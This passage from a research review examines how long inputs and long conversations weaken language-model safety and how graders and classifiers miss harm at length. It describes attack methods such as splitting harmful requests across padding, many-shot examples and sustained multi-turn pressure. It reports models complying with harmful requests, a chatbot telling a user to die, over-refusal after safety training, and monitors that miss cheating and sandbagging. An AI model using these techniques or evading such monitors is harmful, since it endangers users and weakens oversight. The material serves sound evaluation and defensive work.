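| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 27% | 5% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 8% | 19% | 22% |
| Average of all 15 | 95% | 56% | 43% | 42% |

Most of the fall comes from splitting the request, which cuts the average from almost 100% to 56% before any long input is added. Adding 64,000 tokens lowers it by another 14 points, nearly all within the first 16,000 tokens. The added length made a large difference to GPT-oss-120b and little to Claude Haiku 4.5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash became somewhat safer. At 64,000 tokens, the gap between intact and split requests is 52.6 points (95% interval 49.2 to 56.1), much too large to be chance. The researchers calculated the interval by resampling whole requests, so that repeated use of the same request didn't make the result look too precise.

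A model might also have answered safely because it couldn't assemble the fragments. To check, Fu and colleagues split harmless requests in the same way and gave them to three of the models, which reconstructed 95% to 100% of them. Gemini 3 Flash did this at every length, so a lack of understanding doesn't explain why, at 64,000 tokens, it fully complied with 98% of the harmful requests in two of the three kinds of split.

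The check also casts some doubt on the high safety scores for intact requests. GPT-oss-20b responded safely to 99% of the intact harmful requests at 64,000 tokens, but it found and answered only 75% of the intact harmless ones, so some of its apparent refusals may have been failures to find the request. The 75% is a rough figure, because the percentages in this check are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 cases each.

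Both GPT-oss models did better with more reasoning. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b was safe 12% of the time on its lowest reasoning setting, 40% on the middle one and 63% on the highest. The reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens showed that it put the fragments together without recognising the result as harmful in 73% of cases on the lowest setting and 13% on the highest. Two versions of another small model, both given extra safety training, did much better on the fragments but refused 41% and 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original.

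Because the tester knows the original harmful request, the grader can be given that request along with the model's answer, and doesn't have to read the book or work out the hidden aim. Three graders gave the same score about 96% of the time. However, only complete compliance counts as unsafe, so partly harmful or confused answers are recorded as safe.

It is also unclear how much harm these failures would do. When the fragments already include technical details, a model that complies is partly repeating what the attacker supplied. That is less serious than providing new information, but it shows that the model's refusals depend heavily on how openly the user states the aim.

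### Padding an agent's task

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested the actions of AI agents rather than models' answers. They used AgentHarm, a public set of harmful and harmless tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools such as web search and social media. They chose the easiest version, with detailed instructions and a hint about the first tool, so that the agents would normally succeed. They added padding before or after the task, usually up to 200,000 tokens.

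The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles related to the kind of task, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent was told to ignore. The four models behaved very differently with random tokens placed after the task:

| Model | Context window | Harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Score fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
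| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, reached zero at 200,000 | Fell from about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Score fell by about 10 points | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further | Stayed very high |

Hadeliya and colleagues say in their summary that the models with windows of one to two million tokens lost more than half of their task performance by 100,000 tokens. That fits Grok 4 Fast better than GPT-4.1-nano, which declined more gradually. They also give two figures for Grok's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens, about 10% in the summary and 40%, about half the original rate, in the main text. Both figures represent a large drop, while GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose at the same length. Developers therefore can't assume that padding will affect different models' refusals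 in the same way.

The kind of padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano did best on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by encyclopedia articles, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok deteriorated faster when the padding came after the task. The researchers suggest this is because the instructions are then far from the point where the agent starts work. The instructions are similarly far back when an agent has collected a long log since receiving them.

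In a small share of cases, the agent refused only after using at least one tool. These late refusals became relatively more common with long padding, especially for Grok. An agent that looks up a victim's address and then declines to write a threatening letter would count as having refused, even though it had already completed part of the harmful task.

### Why a model that fails at everything can look safe

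To complete a harmful task, an agent has to be willing to try and able to succeed. The share of harmful tasks it completes is roughly

(1 − refusal rate) × success rate when it tries.

Counting only completed harmful tasks can make a model look safer when it is refusing fewer of them. In an invented example, a model given short inputs refuses 40 of 100 harmful tasks and succeeds at 90% of the rest, so it completes 54. With long inputs, it refuses only 10 but succeeds at 20% of the rest, so it completes 18. The number of completed tasks falls by two-thirds, even though the model attempts 90 tasks instead of 60. If the next version refuses just as few long-input tasks but succeeds at 90% of the rest, it will complete 81.

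Scores on harmless tasks show how much of the change on harmful tasks is due to ability. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose from 5% to 40%, which alone would reduce its completion of harmful tasks to 63% of the original level. Its score on harmless tasks also halved. Together, the two effects would reduce completion to 32%, close to the threefold fall that Hadeliya and colleagues measured on harmful tasks. This estimate is rough because their scores give credit for partial progress, but it suggests that lost ability contributed at least as much as the extra refusals.

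Even the extra refusals may not reflect better judgement. An agent that has lost track of its task among 200,000 random tokens might say it can't help, and a grader could record that as a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals they counted. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000 while its ability continued to decline, which is more consistent with confusion than with caution.

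The same doubt applies to Gemini 2.5 Flash in the fragment experiment, where the share of safe responses rose from 8% to 22% as the input got longer. The model may have become better at recognizing harmful aims, or it may have begun to miss some of the fragments. We can't tell which, because the harmless check didn't include this model.

Models commonly perform worse on long inputs. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, a company that builds search tools for AI applications, covers 18 models at 8 input lengths and 11 positions. The testers kept the questions fixed and added only irrelevant text, and performance fell as the inputs grew, even on simple tasks. Safety testers should therefore expect most models to lose some ability and run a harmless task of similar difficulty at every length.

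Attackers can choose the length of an input. They would avoid lengths that leave the model too confused to do harm and look for one where its refusals have weakened but its ability has not. DeepSeek-V3.1 may be a mild example. Its scores on harmful tasks rose with padding of up to 50,000 tokens, where it refused slightly less often, and fell again near its limit. A tester who tried only the shortest and longest inputs would have missed the rise.

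### How much carries over to a million tokens

Most of these inputs are far shorter than a million tokens.

| Experiment | Length in tokens | Share of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | About 7,200 on average | 0.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | About 56,000 on average | 5.6% |
| Fu and colleagues | Up to 64,000 | 6.4% |
| Haize Labs | Up to 120,000 | 12% |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | Up to 200,000, with one model also tested at 800,000 | 20%, and 80% for one model |

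Extending these trends to a million tokens would be risky. A test of Grok 4 Fast that stopped at 50,000 tokens would not have shown its collapse, and the trend in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals reversed somewhere between 200,000 and 800,000 tokens. The most recent Google models in these experiments are from the Gemini 3 generation, and newer models may handle long inputs better.

The planted text may also be unnaturally easy to notice. A call for murder stands out in the middle of an essay about start-up companies. Chroma found that models retrieved a sentence about search technology from a collection of essays more easily than a sentence on the essays' own subjects. In a collection of research papers, the subject of the sentence made little difference. A real attacker would try to make an instruction look like part of the document, so a model that detects conspicuous text might still miss a disguised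 instruction. The model might also recognize from a conspicuous passage that it is being tested.

More realistic padding makes it harder to identify what caused a change in the model's behavior. Random words help isolate the effect of length, but an input with 200,000 of them is unrealistic. A relevant document is realistic, but it changes the input's subject as well as its length, and in the experiments of Lu and colleagues relevance had a large effect of its own. Testers therefore need both kinds of padding. The complaint that Google's 2024 long-context safety test was unrepresentative would also apply to most of these experiments if each were the only evidence.

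A test that plants a harmful request can only find harms that somebody thought of beforehand. Suppose a tester hides a request for weapon instructions in a company's archive, and the model refuses it but reveals an employee's medical history from another page. The grader records a success because it checks only for weapon instructions. The method also works poorly for harm that builds up over many turns of a conversation, because there may be no single passage to plant.

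## Long conversations and many examples: laboratory and real-world evidence

A long conversation can lead a model to give unsafe answers even when no single message would have caused them. The model learns from its input, which includes the user's earlier messages and its own earlier replies, so each turn can shift the next answer slightly.

Developers deliberately give models many worked examples in a prompt. This can work roughly as well as fine-tuning, so Google suggests trying it when a Gemini model isn't yet good enough for a product. Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that unsafe answers also become predictably more likely as examples accumulate. Both effects seem to come from the same kind of learning, so removing one while keeping the other would probably be hard.

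### How examples add up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat each example as a piece of evidence about how the model is supposed to behave. In their account, the probability *p* that the model shows a behaviour after *N* examples of it follows

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + *γN*^(1 − *α*)

The constant *b* sets how likely the behaviour is with no examples at all, *γ* is the weight of the evidence, and *α* makes each further example count for less than the one before. With invented values of −6, 0.5 and 0.5, the formula gives:

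| Examples in the input | 0 | 16 | 64 | 144 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the behaviour | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The chance hardly changes with the first examples, then rises steeply and finally levels off. At 256 examples, deleting any one of them would lower it only from 88.1% to 87.9%, so a search for a single passage responsible would find none.

Safety training may only delay the rise in unsafe behaviour. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The training made unsafe behaviour less likely at the start, but enough examples still brought it back. In the invented case, suppose extra training lowers *b* from −6 to −9. The behaviour becomes 20 times rarer with no examples, but the halfway point only moves from 144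 examples to 324. A tester using short prompts would therefore report a large improvement that someone with a million-token window would barely notice.

### Forecasting long inputs from short ones

This regularity is useful to evaluators because short runs take little compute. If the same curve holds at every length, they can measure it on short inputs and extrapolate to long ones.

A power law is a simple curve to try. Suppose a tester finds unsafe answers in 1% of runs with 4 examples, 4% with 16 and 10.5% with 64. The tester takes the negative logarithm of each rate, which gives 4.61, 3.22 and 2.26. Each number is about 70% of the one before, and each time the number of examples has quadrupled. Continuing the pattern gives a forecast (all these numbers are invented, with 200 tokens per example):

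| Examples | Tokens | −ln *p* | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 800 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 3.22 | 4% (measured) |
| 64 | 12,800 | 2.26 | 10.5% (measured) |
| 256 | 51,200 | 1.58 | 21% (forecast) |
| 1,024 | 204,800 | 1.11 | 33% (forecast) |
| 4,096 | 819,200 | 0.77 | 46% (forecast) |

With 1,000 runs at each of the three short lengths, sampling error alone could put the forecast for full length anywhere between about 36% and 56%. The tester then checks the forecast with 50 runs at full length. If 24 of the 50 answers (48%) are unsafe, the result is consistent with the forecast. The short runs and the check together use about 58 million tokens, while 1,000 runs at each of the six lengths would use 1.1 billion.

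If only three of the 50 are unsafe, something changed between 12,800 and 819,200 tokens. The model may have lost track of the input, as Grok 4 Fast seemed to when researchers padded its tasks. Or the software around the model may have started dropping or summarising old messages, so the model never received most of the examples. The power law's constants describe the model's behaviour on short inputs, and even a perfect fit there can't show whether a different process takes over later. The tester would need runs at intermediate lengths to find out where it does. Even if a check at one length succeeds, the unsafe rate could still be higher than predicted at lengths in between, so it is better to spread the long runs over two or three lengths.

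Choosing the wrong curve can cause an equally large error. In the table for the first formula, the chance of the behaviour was 0.2% with no examples and 1.8% with 16. A straight line through those two points predicts about 25% at 256 examples, but the formula gives 88%.

In one test of such forecasts, Bigelow and colleagues predicted the halfway points for Llama 3.1 8B with a correlation of 0.97. However, they also altered the model's internal activations with varying strength, and they tested the predictions on held-out strengths, not on longer inputs. They used at most 128 examples.

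In the more relevant test, Arora and colleagues fitted several curves to the first 5% of the points and predicted the other 95%. The power law's typical error was 2.7% of the average value when it was fitted to all the data, and 6.2% when it was used to predict. A power law with one more adjustable constant fitted equally well but predicted worst, with an error of 11.4%, so a good fit is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate. This test used small models trained on artificial data. On seven real models, the average error was around 16% even without forecasting, and the researchers left out the last tenth of the context window because many models deteriorated there.

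### A hundred turns of pressure

In a real conversation, the user reacts to each answer, which makes the input harder to control. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, September 2026) automated the user. One copy of a model played a person who keeps pursuing a harmful goal, and another copy played the assistant. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

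The researchers tested three open-weight models with two opening prompts, one asking for specialised medical advice and the other about building weapons. They counted each message from either side as a turn, with the opening prompt as turn 0. For short conversations, they had both sides write two versions of every message up to turn 11 (the assistant's sixth reply). This produced a tree of 2,048 possible conversations, and they built ten such trees for each model and prompt. Each further turn would double the size of a tree, so for long conversations they instead sampled 2,500 single paths per model and prompt, up to turn 101 (the assistant's 51st reply).

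| Safe replies | Turn 1 | Turn 11 | Turn 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In one tree, for Llama and the medical prompt, the share of safe replies fell from nearly all to roughly 45% by turn 11. The averages over ten trees range from 38% to 61%. About 70% of the total decline came within the first six replies, and the rest came over the next 45. A test of six replies would therefore have caught most of the decline while using a tiny fraction of a million tokens.

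Each tree has only two first replies, so the turn 1 rates for ten trees are based on 20 replies, and a score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as 84%. That uncertainty is small compared with the falls of 39 to 57 points. The bigger limitation is that two prompts can't show how common the decline is, and all three models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

The number of turns, the user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies all grow together, and Salmani and Lewis's experiment doesn't separate their effects. The paper's best evidence that the history matters is that Llama Guard rated the simulated user's messages as safer over time while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have become safer too. But a message as mild as "go on" can still pursue a harmful goal, so Salmani and Lewis don't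 conclude that accumulated context is the sole cause of the decline. The classifier could also be wrong, because a conversation full of hostile requests might make it judge the same reply more harshly.

Researchers could separate these explanations by replaying the user's last message in an empty conversation, and again after 100 turns of harmless talk. If the assistant answers unsafely only after the original history, the content of that history is responsible.

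### The history and the latest message

Other experiments suggest that the latest message matters more. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with three open-weight models and used the models' internal activations to track how far each moved from its usual assistant character. The models stayed close to it when helping with code or writing but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical talk about AI. This drift made harmful answers moderately more likely.

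The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. This suggests that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on what came before. The two studies may still be compatible, because what a user writes at turn 15 depends on the previous 14 turns.

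A single follow-up can be enough to cause a failure. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users say they intend to treat themselves. Of the 2,915 that began with a safe answer, 54% had an unsafe one at the next turn and 61% had one by the end. The second answer was unsafe 22% of the time when users asked how to obtain a medicine, but 80% of the time when they compared themselves with other people. Because the 61% figure includes every conversation with at least one unsafe answer, it would rise with every extra turn even if the model never got worse. In about a fifth of the conversations with an unsafe second answer, the model recovered and gave a safe third one.

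*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the best control for length, though it studies a much milder change. It uses 57 real sessions, mostly of people writing software with an AI agent. The researchers copied each conversation at various points, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as which programming language it likes best, and compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but name Python after part of a real session.

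On one long session, 17 of 23 models shifted by at least 0.3 points on a three-point scale of how much they sounded like a standard assistant. The filler text used for comparison was just as long, so length alone doesn't explain the shift. The shift appeared by the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards, so a steady build-up seems unlikely. Most of the tests used about 30,000 characters of each session, roughly 7,500 tokens, but runs with the full history showed the same pattern. Unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the general kind of text seems to matter more than the particular history.

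These results concern a model's manner, and a change such as saying it likes Python does no harm. The size of the shift also depends heavily on the grader. When Ding and colleagues used five different graders on the larger set of sessions, the graders disagreed even on the direction of the average change.

### What companies have said about long chats

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of a model's safety training may degrade. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

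OpenAI published the statement while facing a lawsuit from the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who say that ChatGPT assisted in his suicide. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reports that a spokesperson repeated the point to the press. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, and OpenAI can see far more conversations than any outside researcher. But it published no failure rates with the statement, and linking the problem to long chats may make it sound rarer than it is.

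Two months later, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI didn't say whether this meant 95% of replies or 95% of conversations. If it meant replies, and failures were independent, a 50-reply conversation would have only an 8% chance of containing no failure.

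In May 2026, OpenAI still called recognizing risks that emerge over time a difficult, long-term challenge. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), it reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 10% to 15% or from 60% to 90%.

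OpenAI also introduced short notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. Google has made a simpler change to Gemini. Once the app offers professional help, the option stays on screen for the rest of the conversation, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. A fixed button is a sensible precaution because it works equally well however long the conversation gets and whatever the model writes.

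### The Gemini incident and what case reports can show

In November 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini app for homework about the challenges facing older adults. The app replied with a paragraph of abuse that called him a burden on society and asked him to die. His sister, who was sitting next to him, told reporters that they were both "thoroughly freaked out". In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Google said that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this one had violated its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. In a second statement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, Google said that the incident appeared to be isolated and that it was preventing the conversation from being continued or shared further while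 it investigated.

The incident proves that a released Google product could produce such a reply during ordinary homework, whatever its average score on safety tests. It is much weaker evidence about long conversations. TechRadar's *Did Google's Gemini AI spontaneously threaten a user?* reports that the abuse came at the bottom of the chat log, but most people would stop chatting after a message like that, so it would probably be at the bottom whatever the cause. Google's claim that the incident was "isolated" is also hard to assess without knowing how many conversations the company had searched for similar replies.

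Lawsuits add more serious cases, but the facts are less certain. In March 2026, a father sued Google over the death of his 36-year-old son. He alleges that Gemini persuaded his son to take his own life and told him to carry out a mass attack near Miami's international airport (Angelo, 2026, *Google's AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love*). No outsider can rerun the conversation with a shorter history to see whether the replies would have been different.

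Even a large collection of cases can mislead. Suppose a chatbot has 900,000 short conversations with two replies each and 100,000 long ones with 50 replies each. Journalists find ten abusive replies, eight of them in long conversations. A long conversation is 36 times as likely to contain an abusive reply. But the long conversations include 5 million replies and the short ones only 1.8 million, so the rate is 1.6 per million replies in long conversations and 1.1 in short ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People in distress may also talk to a chatbot for longer, and journalists are more likely to hear about cases that end badly.

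Companies have the data to correct for some of this. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users each week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, though it warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly. It doesn't break the figure down by conversation length. If it published the rate of bad replies at turn 5 and at turn 100 for users with similar problems, outsiders could begin to tell whether long conversations are more dangerous or just contain more replies.

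## Using language models to read what people cannot

People can't realistically read a thousand million-token inputs, so evaluators leave most of the work to language-model graders. Google was already counting policy violations with automatic classifiers in 2024. Graders are fast and cheap, but they miss things, and many miss more as the text gets longer. Evaluators need a way to measure how much the graders miss without reading everything themselves.

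### How a grader reaches a verdict

A grader's prompt contains the text to judge and a rubric that defines each possible verdict. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe building one after AI agents did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking puzzles. Some transcripts showed agents refusing steps as too dangerous or giving up halfway. The researchers first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but the agents refused in too many different ways. They then gave a language model each transcript in full and asked it to choose one of four labels:

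- no refusal, if the agent earnestly tries to solve the puzzle
- partial refusal, if it shows some reluctance but makes real progress
- indirect refusal, if it avoids the task without openly refusing
- critical refusal, if it keeps refusing and never attempts the task

The grader also has to explain its choice and cite the messages that support it. Dubois and colleagues advise asking for the explanation before the verdict, because this improves the reasoning and shows when the grader has misunderstood the rubric.

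They then compared the grader with human labels on 400 samples. It chose the correct label out of four 99.0% of the time. On the simpler question of whether the agent refused at all, its F1 score was 0.998. (F1 combines the share of real cases that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) This is an excellent result on a fairly easy task, since refusals are usually obvious. The researchers list as an open question whether graders become less reliable on longer transcripts.

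In early runs, the grader sometimes continued the hacking puzzle instead of judging the transcript. Clearer instructions and explicit transcript boundaries help prevent this, but an attacker could probably cause the same failure deliberately by planting instructions in the transcript.

### What the shortcuts lose

When a text is too long for the grader to handle well, evaluators have several ways to shorten the job.

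| Shortcut | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The grader judges each piece separately | Harm that is visible only when distant passages are combined |
| Summarising | A model condenses the text and the grader judges the summary | Details that the summary leaves out |
| Searching first | A search selects the passages that the grader sees | Harm in words that the search didn't cover |
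| Filtering | The grader sees only certain messages, such as the last ten | Anything in the other messages |
| Stopping early | The grader stops at the first hit | Whatever happens afterwards |

Dubois and colleagues decided against splitting and early stopping for their refusal grader because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

Splitting would also fail on the fragmented requests of Fu and colleagues, because a grader given one fragment at a time might reasonably pass them all. Overlapping the pieces helps only when the fragments are close together. A summary could bring distant fragments together, but only if the summariser identifies them as important, which is most of the grader's task.

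### How well models notice harmful sentences

Reading the whole text at once avoids these losses but creates another problem. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, October 2025) tested three small open models by giving them numbered lists of sentences and asking for the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences came mostly from tweets and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for toxic language, offensive language or hate speech. The researchers changed one property of the list at a time and ran each setting 128 times.

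- **Length:** When they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences and more of their picks were wrong.
- **Share of the text:** The models found a larger portion of the harmful sentences when these were more common. They balanced misses and false alarms best when about a quarter of the text was harmful.
- **Position:** In lists of 1,500 tokens, the models generally did best on harmful sentences in the first third and worst on those in the last third.
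- **Type:** Explicit harm was easier to find than implicit harm. Even with one sentence at a time, Qwen2.5 7B caught 87% of the explicitly offensive sentences but only 59% of the implicit ones.

The position result differs from the more familiar finding that models overlook the middle of a text, so a tester shouldn't assume that one part of an input is always the weak spot.

The models were fairly good at estimating how much of a list was harmful, but often picked the wrong sentences. A grader with this weakness could give a roughly correct figure for the amount of harm in an archive while citing the wrong pages.

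Judging each sentence alone caught more of the toxic sentences but produced many false alarms. Llama 3 8B found 98% of them this way, and it flagged 37% of the collection when only 11% was toxic.

The main tests used 600 to 6,000 tokens. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also tested Qwen and Mistral at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens with varying shares of harmful text, and saw the same patterns. They expect the trends to continue at greater lengths. That seems likely, but 30,000 tokens is only 3% of a million. Harmful text also made up a much larger share of these lists than of a typical planted-passage test. It was at least 5% here, while a 100-token paragraph in a million-token archive makes up 0.01%, which is 500 times less. Today's best models would surely do better than these three, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

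### Why safety classifiers lose a harmful passage

Developers also train dedicated classifiers to label text as safe or unsafe, often to block harmful requests and answers in real time. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a test of 13 such classifiers on harmful passages planted in harmless Wikipedia text. The inputs ranged from 256 to 32,768 words (roughly 44,000 tokens). For the two classifiers with both a strict and a loose setting, the averages below use the strict one.

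| Harmful inputs caught | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 9% | 7% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% |
| Average of 13 | 76% | 45% | 25% |

Accuracy on safe inputs hardly changed on average, so length mainly made the classifiers miss harmful content. Unsafe recall also fell with length when the padding was chat logs, computer code or Chinese text.

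These results are relevant to the decline in safe replies that Salmani and Lewis measured with Llama Guard 4. If the classifier missed more unsafe replies as the conversations grew longer, the real decline was steeper than they measured.

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues made a second set of inputs in which the harmful passage repeated until it filled the input. Average detection on these fell only from 85% to 68%. Length alone therefore lowers detection somewhat, but most of the loss comes from dilution, as the harmful passage becomes a smaller share of the text.

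The researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the verdict, in six of the classifiers. As the input grew 128-fold, the attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five, and the classifiers' preference for "unsafe" over "safe" shrank with it. Limiting the classifiers to the harmful passage raised detection from 48% to 70%. Limiting them to the same amount of random padding lowered it to 24%, so shortening the input helps only if the harmful passage is kept.

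The main proposed remedy is to split the input. The classifier first judges the whole text, and if it finds nothing unsafe, it may judge pieces of 64 to 512 words separately. The whole input counts as unsafe if any piece does. A table fitted in advance lists the piece size for each input length and the lengths at which splitting is skipped because it doesn't help. Across six classifiers and five sets of test inputs, this raised the average score by about 22 points. A second remedy strengthens the few parts of the model that focus most on harmful passages. It gained about 13 points and needed much less computing.

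Two of the five sets contain only attacks, so a classifier could get a perfect score on them by flagging everything. But the gain from splitting is also about 22 points on the three sets that include safe text, so extra false alarms don't explain it. The classifiers that already handled long inputs well gained almost nothing.

At a million tokens, however, false alarms could become a serious problem. A 750,000-word input makes 1,465 pieces of 512 words. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless piece in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag 77% of harmless inputs of that length. To keep that figure to 5%, it could wrongly flag only about one piece in 29,000. Larger pieces would mean fewer chances for a false alarm but would bring back some of the dilution.

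### Correcting a count for the grader's errors

An evaluator who knows a grader's error rates can correct its count. The flags consist of the harmful cases it detects and the harmless ones it flags by mistake, so:

flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

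Statisticians have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language models. Suppose a grader flags 1.5% of a model's answers as harmful and has a false positive rate of 1%. The true rate of harmful answers is about 0.56% if the grader detects 90% of them, and about 1.1% if it detects only 45%.

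This can hide the effect that a long-input test is meant to detect. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of short inputs and 1% of long ones, while the grader's detection rate falls from 90% to 45%. If the grader also wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers at both lengths, it flags about 1.44% of all answers in each case, so the uncorrected results don't show that the rate of harmful answers has doubled.

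A fall of that size is realistic for some graders. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), seven models monitored agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop. Graders also differ widely even when length does not change. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of models that monitor other models for misbehaviour, found miss rates from below 10% to about 70%. Some models that rarely raised false alarms missed much of the misbehaviour.

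A grader's error rates can also depend on which model it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used language models to mark two other models' answers to biology questions. One grader was moderately good at telling one model's right answers from its wrong ones, but close to chance on the other's. Applying the same error rates to both models when comparing them gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends checking the grader separately on each model, and the same argument applies to checking it at each input length.

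When harm is rare, a small error in the false positive rate can also change the corrected rate of harm a lot. Suppose the evaluator estimated the 1% false positive rate from 10 false alarms on 1,000 harmless inputs. The real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Even if the detection rate is known to be 90%, the corrected rate of harm could then be anywhere from zero to about 1.1%. With 10,000 harmless inputs, that range narrows to roughly 0.3% to 0.8%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty from both the test and the calibration, and a method for deciding how many correct and incorrect examples to label. When harm is rare, most of the effort should usually go into harmless examples. Testers can build these from text they already know to be harmless, so nobody has to read them again.

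### What human checks can establish

If people read 300 randomly chosen cases in full and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Reading that many short answers takes a few days, but reading that many million-token inputs takes 15,000 hours, or seven and a half working years, and finding no violations still wouldn't distinguish a rate of 0.9% from zero.

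Citations greatly reduce how much people have to read. Suppose a grader flags 150 of 10,000 inputs and cites a passage for each. Reading 1,000 words around each citation takes about 10 hours, while reading the 150 inputs in full would take 7,500. A citation also gives the reader something to check when a grader reports content that isn't in the input, which Dubois and colleagues say happens. A single citation may not be enough if the harm depends on several passages.

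Checking the grader's flags, even perfectly, doesn't show how many harmful answers it missed. In the 1.5% example, about 51 of the 150 flags would be correct whether the grader detects 90% of harmful answers or 45%. Sampling the unflagged inputs can show the difference, but it is inefficient. A grader that detects 45% would miss about 62 harmful answers across the 10,000 inputs, and an evaluator who read 300 of the unflagged inputs would still have about a 15% chance of finding none of them.

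Planting known errors takes much less work because nobody has to read the long inputs. The tester inserts, say, 200 harmful passages at recorded places, runs the grader and counts how many it finds. If it finds 90, its detection rate is 45%, with a 95% range of about 38% to 52%. If the false positive rate is exactly 1%, the true rate of harm is then between about 1.0% and 1.3%.

Planted passages may stand out more than natural ones, though, which would make the measured detection rate too high and the corrected rate of harm too low. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) partly solves this problem. METR had started using language models to look for cheating and deliberate underperformance in its evaluations, but it had no labelled transcripts to test them on. It therefore collected natural examples, examples it had prompted agents to produce, and a large set of runs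 confirmed to be harmless. Testers can use these to check whether a grader that catches the prompted behaviour also catches the natural kind.

### Tools for searching transcripts

Several organisations have built software that uses graders, mainly to analyse agents' transcripts. *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, from the AI research lab Transluce, notes that a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Transluce makes Docent, which lets users search a collection of transcripts for a behaviour they describe in ordinary words. Docent also helps them turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a rubric that a grader can apply.

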